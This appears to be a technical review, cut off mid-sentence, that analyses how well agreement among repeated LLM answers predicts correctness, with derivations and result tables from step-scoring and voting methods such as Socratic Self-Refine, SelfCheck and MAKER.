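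Solving a short sub-question is probably closer to direct answering than solving a whole competition problem is, which may help re-solving. But the models people use for re-solving are instruction-trained and often reason before they answer. The theory gives no reason to expect such models to be calibrated, so a step score of 0.8 needn't mean an 80% chance of being right, even with unlimited re-solves.

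### What five matches are worth

Bayes' rule shows how strongly the value of a match depends on scatter. Suppose that 10% of steps are wrong, that right sub-answers recur at a rate $r$ of 95%, and that wrong ones recur at a rate $w$. The odds of an error are 1 to 9 before any re-solving. After $k$ matches in $M$ re-solves, they are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}=\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-w}{1-r}\right)^{M-k}.$$

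The table gives the resulting chance of an error for five re-solves.

| Matches out of five | Wrong answers recur 30% of the time | Wrong answers recur 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 97% | 44% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 0 | over 99.9% | 78% |

If wrong answers recur 30% of the time, five matches reduce the chance of an error from one in ten to about one in 2,900. If they recur 90% of the time, five matches barely reduce it, and even twenty matches out of twenty would leave a 3.6% chance of an error. If wrong answers recurred every time, five matches would raise the chance of an error from 10% to 12.6%, because right answers occasionally vary.

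Real errors recur at different rates, and using the average rate underestimates the chance that a step is wrong after repeated matches. Suppose that four fifths of the wrong steps have answers that recur 30% of the time and the remaining fifth have answers that recur 90% of the time. The average is 42%, which would put the chance of an error after five matches at about 0.19%. The correct figure is 1.7%, nine times as high. Re-solving eliminates nearly all the errors in the first group, so about 98% of the errors that survive five matches come from the second.

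### Small samples and the weakest step

With few re-solves, the score is also a noisy estimate of the recurrence rate. If the re-solves are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(a_t)\,(1-\pi(a_t))}{M}}.$$

For a recurrence rate of 0.6 and $M = 5$, the standard error is about 0.22. In 7.8% of repetitions the same step would score 1, and in 8.7% it would score 0.2 or less. Halving the standard error takes four times as many re-solves. Even five matches out of five are weak evidence that the recurrence rate is close to 1, since by the usual 95% standard they rule out only rates below about 0.55.

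Choosing the step with the lowest score amplifies this noise. If a flawless chain has ten steps, each with a recurrence rate of 0.9, and each step is re-solved five times, all fifty re-solves match with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. More than 99% of such chains therefore contain at least one mismatch, which puts their lowest score below the true rate of 0.9. In 57% of such chains, at least one step scores 0.6 or less.

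A false alarm does limited harm. The vote generally replaces the original sub-answer only if fewer than half of the re-solves match it, which happens at one or more steps in about 8% of these flawless chains. When a false alarm occurs in the other chains, the program proposes the answer the chain already has and wastes a rewrite.

Whether the minimum score also finds real mistakes depends on how much the wrong answers scatter. Suppose one of ten steps is wrong, and the right answers to the other nine each recur 90% of the time. If the wrong answer recurs 30% of the time, that step alone has the lowest score in 87% of chains. If it also recurs 90% of the time, choosing the lowest-scoring step finds the mistake one time in ten, the same as choosing a step at random.

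### How much scatter is enough

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) made the scatter assumption precise in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*. They study the share of the most common answer when a model answers the same question $K$ times. As $K$ grows, this share approaches $\pi_{\max}$, the probability of the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

For small $K$, the share is too high on average, because chance affects which answer is most common in the sample. In their example, four answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With two samples, the share is 1 if they agree, which has probability 0.34, and 0.5 if they don't. The average is 0.67, which is 0.17 above the true value of 0.5. With eight samples, the excess is still 0.04.

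The counting form of the step score avoids this bias because the program fixes the original sub-answer before it reads the re-solves. The bias does affect the replacement answer, which the program chooses because it is the most common. A program can also compute the fraction of sample pairs that agree. This is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two samples agree, $\sum_a \pi(a)^2$, which lies between $\pi_{\max}^2$ and $\pi_{\max}$.

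The threshold comes from a short argument. Let $a^*$ be the true answer and $\beta$ the probability of the most popular wrong answer. The errors have diffuseness $L$ if no wrong answer takes more than a fraction $1/L$ of the total probability of being wrong:

$$\beta\le\frac{1-\pi(a^*)}{L},\qquad L\ge 1.$$

If the model's most probable answer is wrong, then $\pi_{\max}=\beta$, and since $1-\pi(a^*)$ is at most 1, $\pi_{\max}\le 1/L$. The most probable answer must therefore be right if its probability is above $1/L$. This threshold is 1/2 if two wrong answers always share the errors equally, and 1/3 if three do. If all the errors fall on one answer, $L = 1$ and no level of agreement can guarantee that the most probable answer is right.

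The same argument applies to a single step. A wrong sub-answer can't have a recurrence rate above $\beta$, so a rate above $1/L$ certifies the step if its premises and sub-question are sound.

The threshold is harder to use in practice because it applies to the true recurrence rate, which five re-solves estimate poorly. With a threshold of 1/2, five matches out of five are just enough to put the rate above it with 95% confidence, and four out of five are not. With a threshold of 3/4, the same confidence requires at least eleven re-solves, all matching. Calculating $L$ also requires the true answer. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on problems with known answers and applying the threshold elsewhere, which works only if the model's errors are equally diffuse on the new problems.

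### The test on chart-reading models

To measure both agreement and correctness exactly, Khanbayov and Kurban built a program that draws a chart from data and then redraws it with different colours, fonts or plotting software, while the data and the correct answer stay the same. They tested three open image-reading models on 1,050 chart questions each, with eight versions of every chart. The models gave whole answers, so the study didn't test step scores or written chains of thought.

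| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one image | 64.4% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Vote over eight samples for the same image | 64.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Vote over eight redrawn images | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |
| AUROC of agreement across redrawn images | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Accuracy when all eight redrawn images agreed | 90.5% | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| Median $L$ when the favourite answer was wrong | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

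Agreement was clearly informative, but between 8 and 14% of unanimous answers were still wrong. The AUROC values probably overstate somewhat how informative agreement was. The study counted a question as correct only if the model was right on more than half of the eight images, so a question with little agreement could hardly count as correct.

The measured diffuseness $L$ was low, with medians of 1.33 and 1.50, which correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.67. But a median can't support a guarantee, because half the cases lie below it. In 27 to 31% of the cases with a wrong favourite, all the errors fell on a single answer, so $L$ was exactly 1. The paper's limitations section describes $L$ as unmeasured, but an appendix reports these figures.

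Sampling the same image repeatedly helped much less than redrawing it. Voting over repeated samples left accuracy almost unchanged, and agreement among them had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 lower than agreement across redrawn images. Socratic Self-Refine resembles the weaker method because it repeats one fixed prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the models used greedy decoding for the redrawn images and a temperature of 0.7 for the repeated samples.

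How well agreement predicts correctness depends on what varies between attempts, as a software fault in the study showed. In one round, an export failed and a single plotting library drew every chart. Agreement then predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability the model gave its tokens. After the repair, agreement predicted better than log-probability on two models and about equally well on the third. Changing the library affected the answers more than twice as much as any other change of style.

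The models also often reached the right answer from a wrong reading. When Khanbayov and Kurban asked them separately about the values needed for each answer, at least one reading was wrong in about 80% of cases, yet 55 to 62% of those cases had a correct final answer. They didn't check how reliable these separate questions were. Still, agreement on a final answer may be weak evidence that the steps behind it are sound.

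Finally, Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, without indicating which were right. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos had reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method with natural images, but in Khanbayov and Kurban's five training runs, the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the types of chart used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on two types held back. On the held-back types, agreement rose in every run even though accuracy fell.

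Khanbayov and Kurban attribute this to a training objective that rewards agreement and so destroys the diffuseness that made agreement informative. That seems right, but it can't be the full explanation. If training had only made the model's most common answer to each question more common, the majority answers and their accuracy would have stayed the same. Training must also have replaced some correct majority answers with wrong ones. The fall occurred in all five runs, but its size varied widely, and the runs used one model, one training configuration and artificial charts.

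### Independent samples with a shared bias

A common objection to agreement is that a model's samples aren't independent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the standard formula for votes that are correlated. They have in mind several AI agents that answer the same question, each right with probability $p$. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the correctness of two agents, the share of right votes among $N$ agents, $\bar X$, has variance

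$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The variance shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows if the votes are uncorrelated, but never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$ if they are positively correlated. For $p = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.2$, this minimum is 0.048, so no number of agents with this correlation can give a lower variance than five independent agents would.

Re-solves of one step are independent once the prompt is fixed, because the software draws new random numbers for each one and no re-solve includes another's answer in its prompt. But they all come from the same model and the same prompt. If these make a certain mistake likely, they make it likely in every re-solve, and they probably made it likely in the original chain too.

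The correlation appears when one looks across many steps. Suppose a model answers 70% of steps correctly 95% of the time, and the other 30% correctly only 10% of the time. For any one step, knowing that one re-solve was right tells you nothing new about the next if you already know which kind of step it is. If you don't know, a right answer suggests an easy step and makes another right answer more likely. Let $\theta$ be the chance of a right answer at a given step, which is 0.95 or 0.1 here. The correlation across steps is then

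$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In this example, the average accuracy $p$ is 0.695 and $\rho$ is about 0.72. By the variance formula, unlimited re-solves are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes on whether the model is right. More re-solves measure the recurrence rate at each step more precisely, but they can't show whether a high rate comes from knowledge or from a mistake the model makes consistently.

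Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority of independent jurors, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors usually see one shared body of evidence, so their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. For example, twelve jurors may weigh a forged letter independently and all reach the wrong verdict, and adding more jurors wouldn't expose the forgery. Re-solving has the same problem because every attempt shares the prompt and the model's training, and either may lead them all to the same wrong answer.

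Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether shared preferences alone could account for agreement on wrong answers. They ran five open models on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered every question in four runs of 32 samples. For each run in which the majority answer was wrong, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model answered that question correctly and which wrong answers it preferred. They then simulated independent draws from those fixed preferences.

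The simulated draws reproduced all of the observed agreement in each of the ten combinations of model and test (100.1 to 105.6%). The slight excess comes from estimating the preferences from only three runs. When the simulation spread the wrong answers evenly over the alternatives, it reproduced only about 43 to 67% of the agreement. Independent samples can therefore agree strongly on a wrong answer if the model gives that answer more often than other wrong ones.

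The same kind of simulation explained less of the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family (81 to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME). Those samples came from the data behind *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), for which 53 people wrote their own prompts. Differences between prompts could have shifted the model's preferences from run to run, so the unexplained agreement doesn't show that samples from one prompt depend on each other. If prompts do shift preferences, rewording a sub-question might expose some mistakes that repeating the same prompt can't, as redrawing the charts did.

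## Experiments that measure final accuracy

If low step scores point to real mistakes, repairing the lowest-scoring step should produce more correct answers. Shi and colleagues tested Socratic Self-Refine on five sets of problems: 681 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, 100 zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who owns what) and 100 small Sudoku grids. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, and repeated some of the tests with two of Google's Gemini models.

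The comparison methods included Self-Refine and multi-agent debate, in which two copies of the model read each other's solutions and revise or defend their own. Both ran for three rounds, like Socratic Self-Refine. The table gives GPT-5-mini's accuracy in per cent after the last round, averaged over ten repetitions (fifty for the vote), with the spread between repetitions. It omits two other methods, which did worse than debate on every set.

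| Method | MATH, hardest level | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Zebra puzzles | Mini-Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain chain of thought | 83.0 ± 1.0 | 50.7 ± 4.7 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 82.8 ± 2.7 | 42.4 ± 2.4 |
| Vote over five plain chains | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 60.9 ± 3.9 | 49.8 ± 4.2 | 91.0 ± 1.3 | 62.0 ± 3.2 |
| Self-Refine | 87.0 ± 1.4 | 63.3 ± 4.9 | 53.7 ± 6.2 | 82.0 ± 2.6 | 63.6 ± 3.4 |
| Debate | 90.6 ± 0.9 | 63.7 ± 3.8 | 53.3 ± 3.3 | 91.2 ± 1.7 | 90.4 ± 4.0 |
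| SSR-Lin (linear) | 88.4 ± 1.1 | 64.0 ± 5.1 | 55.7 ± 4.5 | 87.7 ± 3.0 | 93.6 ± 1.7 |
| SSR-Ada (adaptive) | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 68.7 ± 4.5 | 60.3 ± 4.6 | 87.3 ± 2.5 | 96.1 ± 2.1 |
| SSR-Plan (plan-checking) | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.8 | 62.0 ± 6.2 | 88.0 ± 1.6 | 94.8 ± 2.5 |

### Competition mathematics with GPT-5-mini

Shi and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 67.6%. This is the 25-point gain on AIME 2025 from a single plain chain of thought (37.0%) to SSR-Plan (62.0%), divided by 37. Self-Refine doesn't score steps and still reaches 53.7%, so most of the gain doesn't require step scores. SSR-Plan beats Self-Refine by 8.3 points. SSR-Lin, the only version that relies on re-solving alone, beats Self-Refine by 2.0 points, which is less than one question out of thirty.

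If the ± figures are standard deviations, as their size suggests, the standard error of the difference between SSR-Lin and Self-Refine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.48^2+6.23^2}{10}}\approx 2.4 \text{ points},$$

so a lead of 2.0 could easily be chance. SSR-Plan's lead is three times its standard error, which makes luck in the sampling an unlikely explanation. But the ten repetitions all used the same thirty questions, and 8.3 points is only two and a half of them, so the lead on a different set of questions could be quite different.

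The other mathematics sets show the same pattern. SSR-Lin beats Self-Refine by 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on MATH, while SSR-Plan beats it by 6.3 and 5.1. SSR-Ada, which re-solves the steps only when the model judge has found nothing wrong, already achieves most of SSR-Plan's lead. Re-solving therefore seems to help more as a second check on solutions the judge has approved than as a substitute for criticism.

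Voting over five refined solutions reduces the differences between the methods. On AIME 2025, it raises Self-Refine to 68.3%, SSR-Lin to 65.5% and SSR-Plan to 71.5%, so SSR-Lin falls behind Self-Refine.

### Sudoku, Gemini and the weaker model

The largest gain from re-solving is on Mini-Sudoku, where SSR-Lin beats Self-Refine by 30 points, far more than the spread. However, debate reaches 90.4% there without scoring any steps, so a method that only makes the model compare two solutions can achieve most of the improvement. On the zebra puzzles, debate and a vote over five plain chains both beat all three versions of Socratic Self-Refine.

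The Gemini results favour re-solving more clearly. With both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, SSR-Lin beat Self-Refine on both AIME tests and the zebra puzzles, by 2.9 to 12.4 points. Flash went from 75.3% to 87.6% on the zebra puzzles, and Flash-Lite went from 60.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2024. With Flash, SSR-Lin was the best of the three SSR versions on every test, so the gains there can't come from the plan check or the judge's criticism. The comparison didn't include debate. Shi and colleagues write that SSR-Ada substantially outperformed all the baselines with Flash on AIME 2025, but in their table it scored 76.30% after the last round, against 76.33% for Self-Refine.

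GPT-4.1-nano benefited much less:

| Method | MATH, hardest level | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Zebra puzzles | Mini-Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain chain of thought | 74.9 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 47.4 |
| Vote over five plain chains | 82.3 | 32.8 | 26.9 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| Self-Refine | 68.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| Debate | 79.3 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| SSR-Lin | 77.1 | 32.7 | 24.0 | 54.6 | 53.1 |
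| SSR-Plan | 76.0 | 27.3 | 22.3 | 56.9 | 47.7 |

Debate did better than every version of Socratic Self-Refine on MATH, AIME 2025 and Mini-Sudoku. Voting over five plain reasoning chains matched or beat the linear version on all five test sets, even though it takes only five model calls and one round of re-solving can take dozens.

One problem is that a weak model sometimes replaces correct answers with wrong ones when it rewrites. On Mini-Sudoku, SSR-Lin produced a correct grid in at least one round in 75.4% of cases, but the grid from the last round was correct in only 53.1%. SSR-Lin, the linear version, rewrites in every round, so the model has repeated chances to spoil a correct solution.

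### Humanity's Last Exam

Many of these experiments used GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort, which left room for improvement. To test a stronger model on harder problems, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5, at medium effort, 915 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. Plain chains of thought scored 28.0%, Self-Refine 26.6% and SSR-Plan 29.6%.

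The small overall gain came entirely from the 478 questions with numerical answers, where accuracy rose from 30.3% with plain chains to 35.6% with SSR-Plan, or 25 more correct answers. On the other 437 questions, accuracy fell from 25.4% to 23.1%, or 10 fewer. GPT-5-mini improved on both kinds of question, but much more on numerical ones (from 17.8% to 26.6%) than on the others (from 14.4% to 16.0%). The paper doesn't report the spread for any of these figures.

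Shi and colleagues suggest that checking and rewriting can make a conceptual answer drift from its original meaning. Some of the loss probably comes from Self-Refine, which is part of SSR-Plan and lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the non-numerical questions to 18.1%. Sub-answers are also harder to compare when they aren't numbers. The grading differed too, with software comparing the numerical answers to the correct ones and GPT-5 grading the rest.

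### How much the rewrite contributes

A method like this can raise accuracy even if its step scores are useless. Let $a$ be the share of solutions that are right before a rewrite, $f$ the share of wrong solutions that the rewrite fixes, and $b$ the share of right ones that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

Suppose that any remark beginning with "Wait" makes the model recheck its work, and that this fixes 35% of the wrong solutions and spoils 10% of the right ones. Accuracy would rise from 37% to about 55%, even if the program had picked the suspicious step at random. Self-Refine and SSR-Lin achieve roughly the same accuracy on AIME 2025. Good step scores should help the model fix more wrong solutions and spoil fewer right ones, but we can't tell from final accuracy how much of either effect is due to the scores.

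One of the paper's ablations, experiments that change a single part of a method, shows how much the rewrite matters. It used SSR-Plan with GPT-5-mini and varied what the model saw when it rewrote a solution.

| What the rewriting prompt contains | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solution in prose | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| The whole solution as sub-questions and answers | 67.7 | 60.3 |
| The prose up to the faulty step | 54.7 | 42.7 |
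| The sub-questions and answers up to the faulty step | 57.0 | 52.0 |

Cutting the prose off at the faulty step lowers accuracy on AIME 2025 by 19 points, to 11 points below Self-Refine, even though the steps are scored the same way. A low step score can therefore lead to a large gain in accuracy or almost none, depending on the prompt that follows it.

A second ablation limited the number of steps to between three and ten. SSR-Lin's accuracy fluctuated, with a slight rise at nine or ten steps on AIME 2024. SSR-Plan's accuracy was stable on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 it peaked at six or seven steps and dropped at ten. These comparisons are hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues grouped the solutions by the number of steps the model actually produced. Harder problems may need longer solutions, so a difference between six steps and ten may reflect how hard the problems are more than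 how finely the solutions are split.

The experiments started with a limit of three steps. A limit of one would have been a useful control, because it would have tested whether splitting the solution helps at all. A second useful control would have been to repair a randomly chosen step, as Tyen and colleagues did, to test whether the scores identify the right step to repair.

### Accuracy at equal cost

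Extra computation alone could explain the gains, because sampling more solutions also raises accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested this by plotting GPT-5-mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 against cost in dollars. SSR-Plan did better than Self-Refine at the same cost, both when they ran more solutions in parallel and when they ran more rounds on one solution. Self-Refine levelled off early as the rounds increased, while SSR-Plan kept improving. In the parallel test, both methods beat a vote over plain chains.

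Computation alone therefore doesn't explain SSR-Plan's lead on this test. But SSR-Plan combines a plan check, Self-Refine and re-solving, and the plots include neither SSR-Lin nor debate, so they don't show how much re-solving adds for the computation it uses. Thirty questions and one model are also limited evidence for a claim about efficiency. The five-chain votes in the tables suggest that the result would differ for GPT-4.1-nano.

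### Later tests and a trained alternative

There seems to be no independent replication of the original procedure on 2026 models. The closest is an adaptation for agents that Diehl and Lim (2026) used as a baseline for their own method in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*. Their agents answer questions by choosing which paragraphs to read and combining facts from them. Before each action, the model splits its reasoning into three steps, and three verifier judgments decide whether each step needs correction. The verifier judges the steps instead of re-solving them, so the adaptation tests the general idea of step-by-step repair but not agreement between new answers.

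The results were mixed. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each collection and scored the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100.

| Model and collection | No checking | Step-by-step repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.7 | 41.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.8 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.2 | 59.5 |
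| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.4 | 34.8 |

Step-by-step repair took about 35 model calls per question, against about 3 without checking. Diehl and Lim did better than both by letting the model read, then answer from the collected text without its earlier reasoning. This took about 5 calls and scored 52 to 75. When the evidence exists separately from the reasoning, discarding a faulty chain of thought may therefore take fewer calls than repairing it. This shortcut isn't available in mathematics, where the intermediate results come from the reasoning itself.

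In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), a small trained add-on accepts or rejects each step as the model writes it, and the model tries again after a rejection. This raised average accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points while using 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens as a single solution. The best methods that worked with whole solutions scored 0.5 to 3.8 points higher than this, but used more than seven times as many tokens as a single solution. The study also included a random control, which the Socratic Self-Refine experiments lacked. Trained rejection beat random rejection while using a similar number of tokens. This is much better evidence that choosing the right step matters than a gain over an unchecked chain would be.

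All these tests use questions with definite answers. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticize research on refinement for typically using such questions, when people often ask models open-ended ones. Shi and colleagues say they haven't tested open-ended domains.

### SelfCheck's weighted votes

SelfCheck is older, but its experiments isolate the effect of the scores better because the method uses them only to weight votes and never rewrites a solution. In 2023, Miao and colleagues tested SelfCheck with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, MathQA's multiple-choice problems and competition problems from MATH. The comparison below uses 500 questions per dataset and two solutions per question.

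With two solutions, the weights can change the result only if exactly one solution is right. An ordinary vote then picks between them at random and is right 50% of the time. GPT-3.5, for example, solved 60.2% of the GSM8K questions both times and 23.0% exactly once, so an ordinary vote gets $60.2 + 23.0/2 = 71.7\%$. SelfCheck got 74.3%, so it chose the right solution for $(74.3-60.2)/23.0$, or 61%, of the questions that GPT-3.5 solved exactly once. The last column of the table gives this share for each combination, calculated from the published figures.

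| Problems | Model that solves | Model that checks | Ordinary vote | SelfCheck | Right choice in split cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 61% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 48% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 62% |
| MathQA | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 64.6% | 70% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 78.3% | 80.9% | 74% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 81.2% | 76% |
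| MATH | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 38.0% | 59% |
| MATH | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 47.9% | 51.3% | 67% |
| MATH | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 47.9% | 48.9% | 55% |

The scores contained some information, since the checker chose correctly in 60 to 75% of split cases, but it was still often wrong. GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's work better than GPT-4 did on GSM8K and MathQA. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the two models making different mistakes, which makes the checker less likely to repeat the error it should find. GPT-4 was the better checker on the harder MATH problems, probably because GPT-3.5 couldn't redo many of the steps correctly.

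But the evidence for this is weak. The difference on MathQA is 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and the difference on GSM8K comes from about 41 split questions.

Miao and colleagues also tested whether sampling more solutions could replace the scores. On 100 MathQA questions, the ordinary vote stopped improving at nine solutions, while the weighted vote kept improving and stayed ahead. More sampling alone would not have closed the gap, at least on this small set.

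### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied repeated answering to a much longer task, the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would make its first mistake after about a thousand moves.

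The MAKER system uses a separate prompt for each move. The prompt contains the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER samples replies until one is ahead of every other by $k$ votes, then uses the winning position in the next prompt. Unlike Socratic Self-Refine, MAKER votes on each step before continuing, so it doesn't have to find and repair a mistake in a finished solution.

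The error formula assumes that the right reply, with probability $p$, competes against a single wrong one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right reply wins. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong reply wins, and since the winner always has exactly $k$ more votes, the swap multiplies the probability by $((1-p)/p)^k$. The right reply therefore wins with probability

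$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and all $s$ steps are right with probability

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

For $p = 0.999$ and a million steps, using a single reply per step has practically no chance of success. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate a task a thousand times longer would need the lead to be about one vote larger.

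The formula also assumes that every step has the same error rate, but Meyerson and colleagues found that some steps were much harder than others. To reduce repeated errors on the same step, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples another. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misread the position early on and then repeatedly contradicted itself until it ran out of space. Discarding badly formatted replies, instead of having a program repair them, also reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

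Using GPT-4.1-mini and accepting an answer once it led by three votes, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Nearly every step needed only a few votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. The printed wrong replies at that step read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. One reply then put disk 13 at the start of the resulting list and the other put it at the end. The program counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the same mistake. Repeated errors are less dangerous when their votes are split, as the theory of diffuse errors predicts.

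Every prompt stated the complete strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model didn't have to work it out. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The researchers had also decided in advance that each step would be one move. They describe this as a test of execution rather than insight.

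In free-form reasoning, a model must choose its own plan, its steps vary in difficulty, and its answers usually have no fixed format that lets a program recognise matches. The million-step result therefore shows that voting can remove almost all random slips from a sound procedure, but the experiment did not test whether voting can reveal an unsound one. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into smaller parts itself and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the tested products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. This comes closer to testing planning, although multiplication has a well-known method.

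### A puzzle where voting fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same voting rule on a shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row contains $n$ red pieces, an empty cell and $n$ blue pieces, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. Each step had its own prompt, which again contained the strategy. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rates with a required lead of three votes and with the researchers' own method.

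| Pieces of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves required | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| Voting at each step | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Length can't explain why voting succeeded with 16 pieces of each colour but never with 15. GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it added a piece when it copied a long run of identical ones. Voting makes an error on such a step more likely. If the model gives the right reply 40% of the time and the same wrong reply otherwise, the right reply is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time, and the first to lead by six only 8%.

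The hard steps differed between models, which fits Miao and colleagues' explanation of why a different checker can help. Starting earlier also helped. On the hardest step with 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it began at that step, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier. LEAD therefore has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one when the ordinary votes disagree, and the program takes a vote among these predictions. LEAD used about five times as many tokens as ordinary voting for 13 to 16 pieces.

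LEAD still depends on disagreement among votes to detect a hard step. With 17 pieces of each colour, the program normally took 17 votes before deciding whether to look ahead. But GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong reply all 17 times so often that the method would almost never have solved the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of votes to 70 before enough of the wrong steps produced a dissenting reply.

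## Tests of whether the scores separate right from wrong reasoning

Final accuracy depends on the rewrite as well as the step scores, so a more direct test is to score finished solutions without changing them and check whether the wrong ones score lower than the right ones. Shi and colleagues report this test for Socratic Self-Refine in an appendix. Re-solving every step had a lower AUROC than asking the same model for a verdict.

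### Socratic Self-Refine as a detector of wrong solutions

The test used GPT-5-mini and four of the problem sets from the accuracy experiments. Because the AIME sets are small, Shi and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, or 3,000 for each year. For the zebra puzzles and Mini-Sudoku, they sampled 10 solutions to each of 100 puzzles. A model judge criticised every solution and rated its confidence from 0 to 5. For comparison, the program split every solution into steps and re-solved each step once, without rewriting. It then combined the step scores into one score per solution by taking their minimum or mean logarithm. Another variant followed the adaptive method.

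Shi and colleagues published the results as charts, without exact figures. They say re-solving had a consistently lower AUROC than the judge, which they hadn't expected. But re-solving had much higher recall, especially on the zebra puzzles and Mini-Sudoku, so it flagged many wrong solutions that the judge had approved.

They repeated the comparison on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad-level problems. Re-solving did not get a higher AUROC than the judge there either. It isn't clear which model they used, since the text names GPT-5-mini for all the detection experiments but the chart's caption names GPT-4.1-nano.

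Lower AUROC and higher recall are compatible, because a detector can find more errors by raising more false alarms. Take 100 wrong and 100 right solutions, with invented results. The judge flags 50 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones, while re-solving flags 80 and 35. If each method gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1+\text{share of wrong flagged}-\text{share of right flagged}}{2},$$

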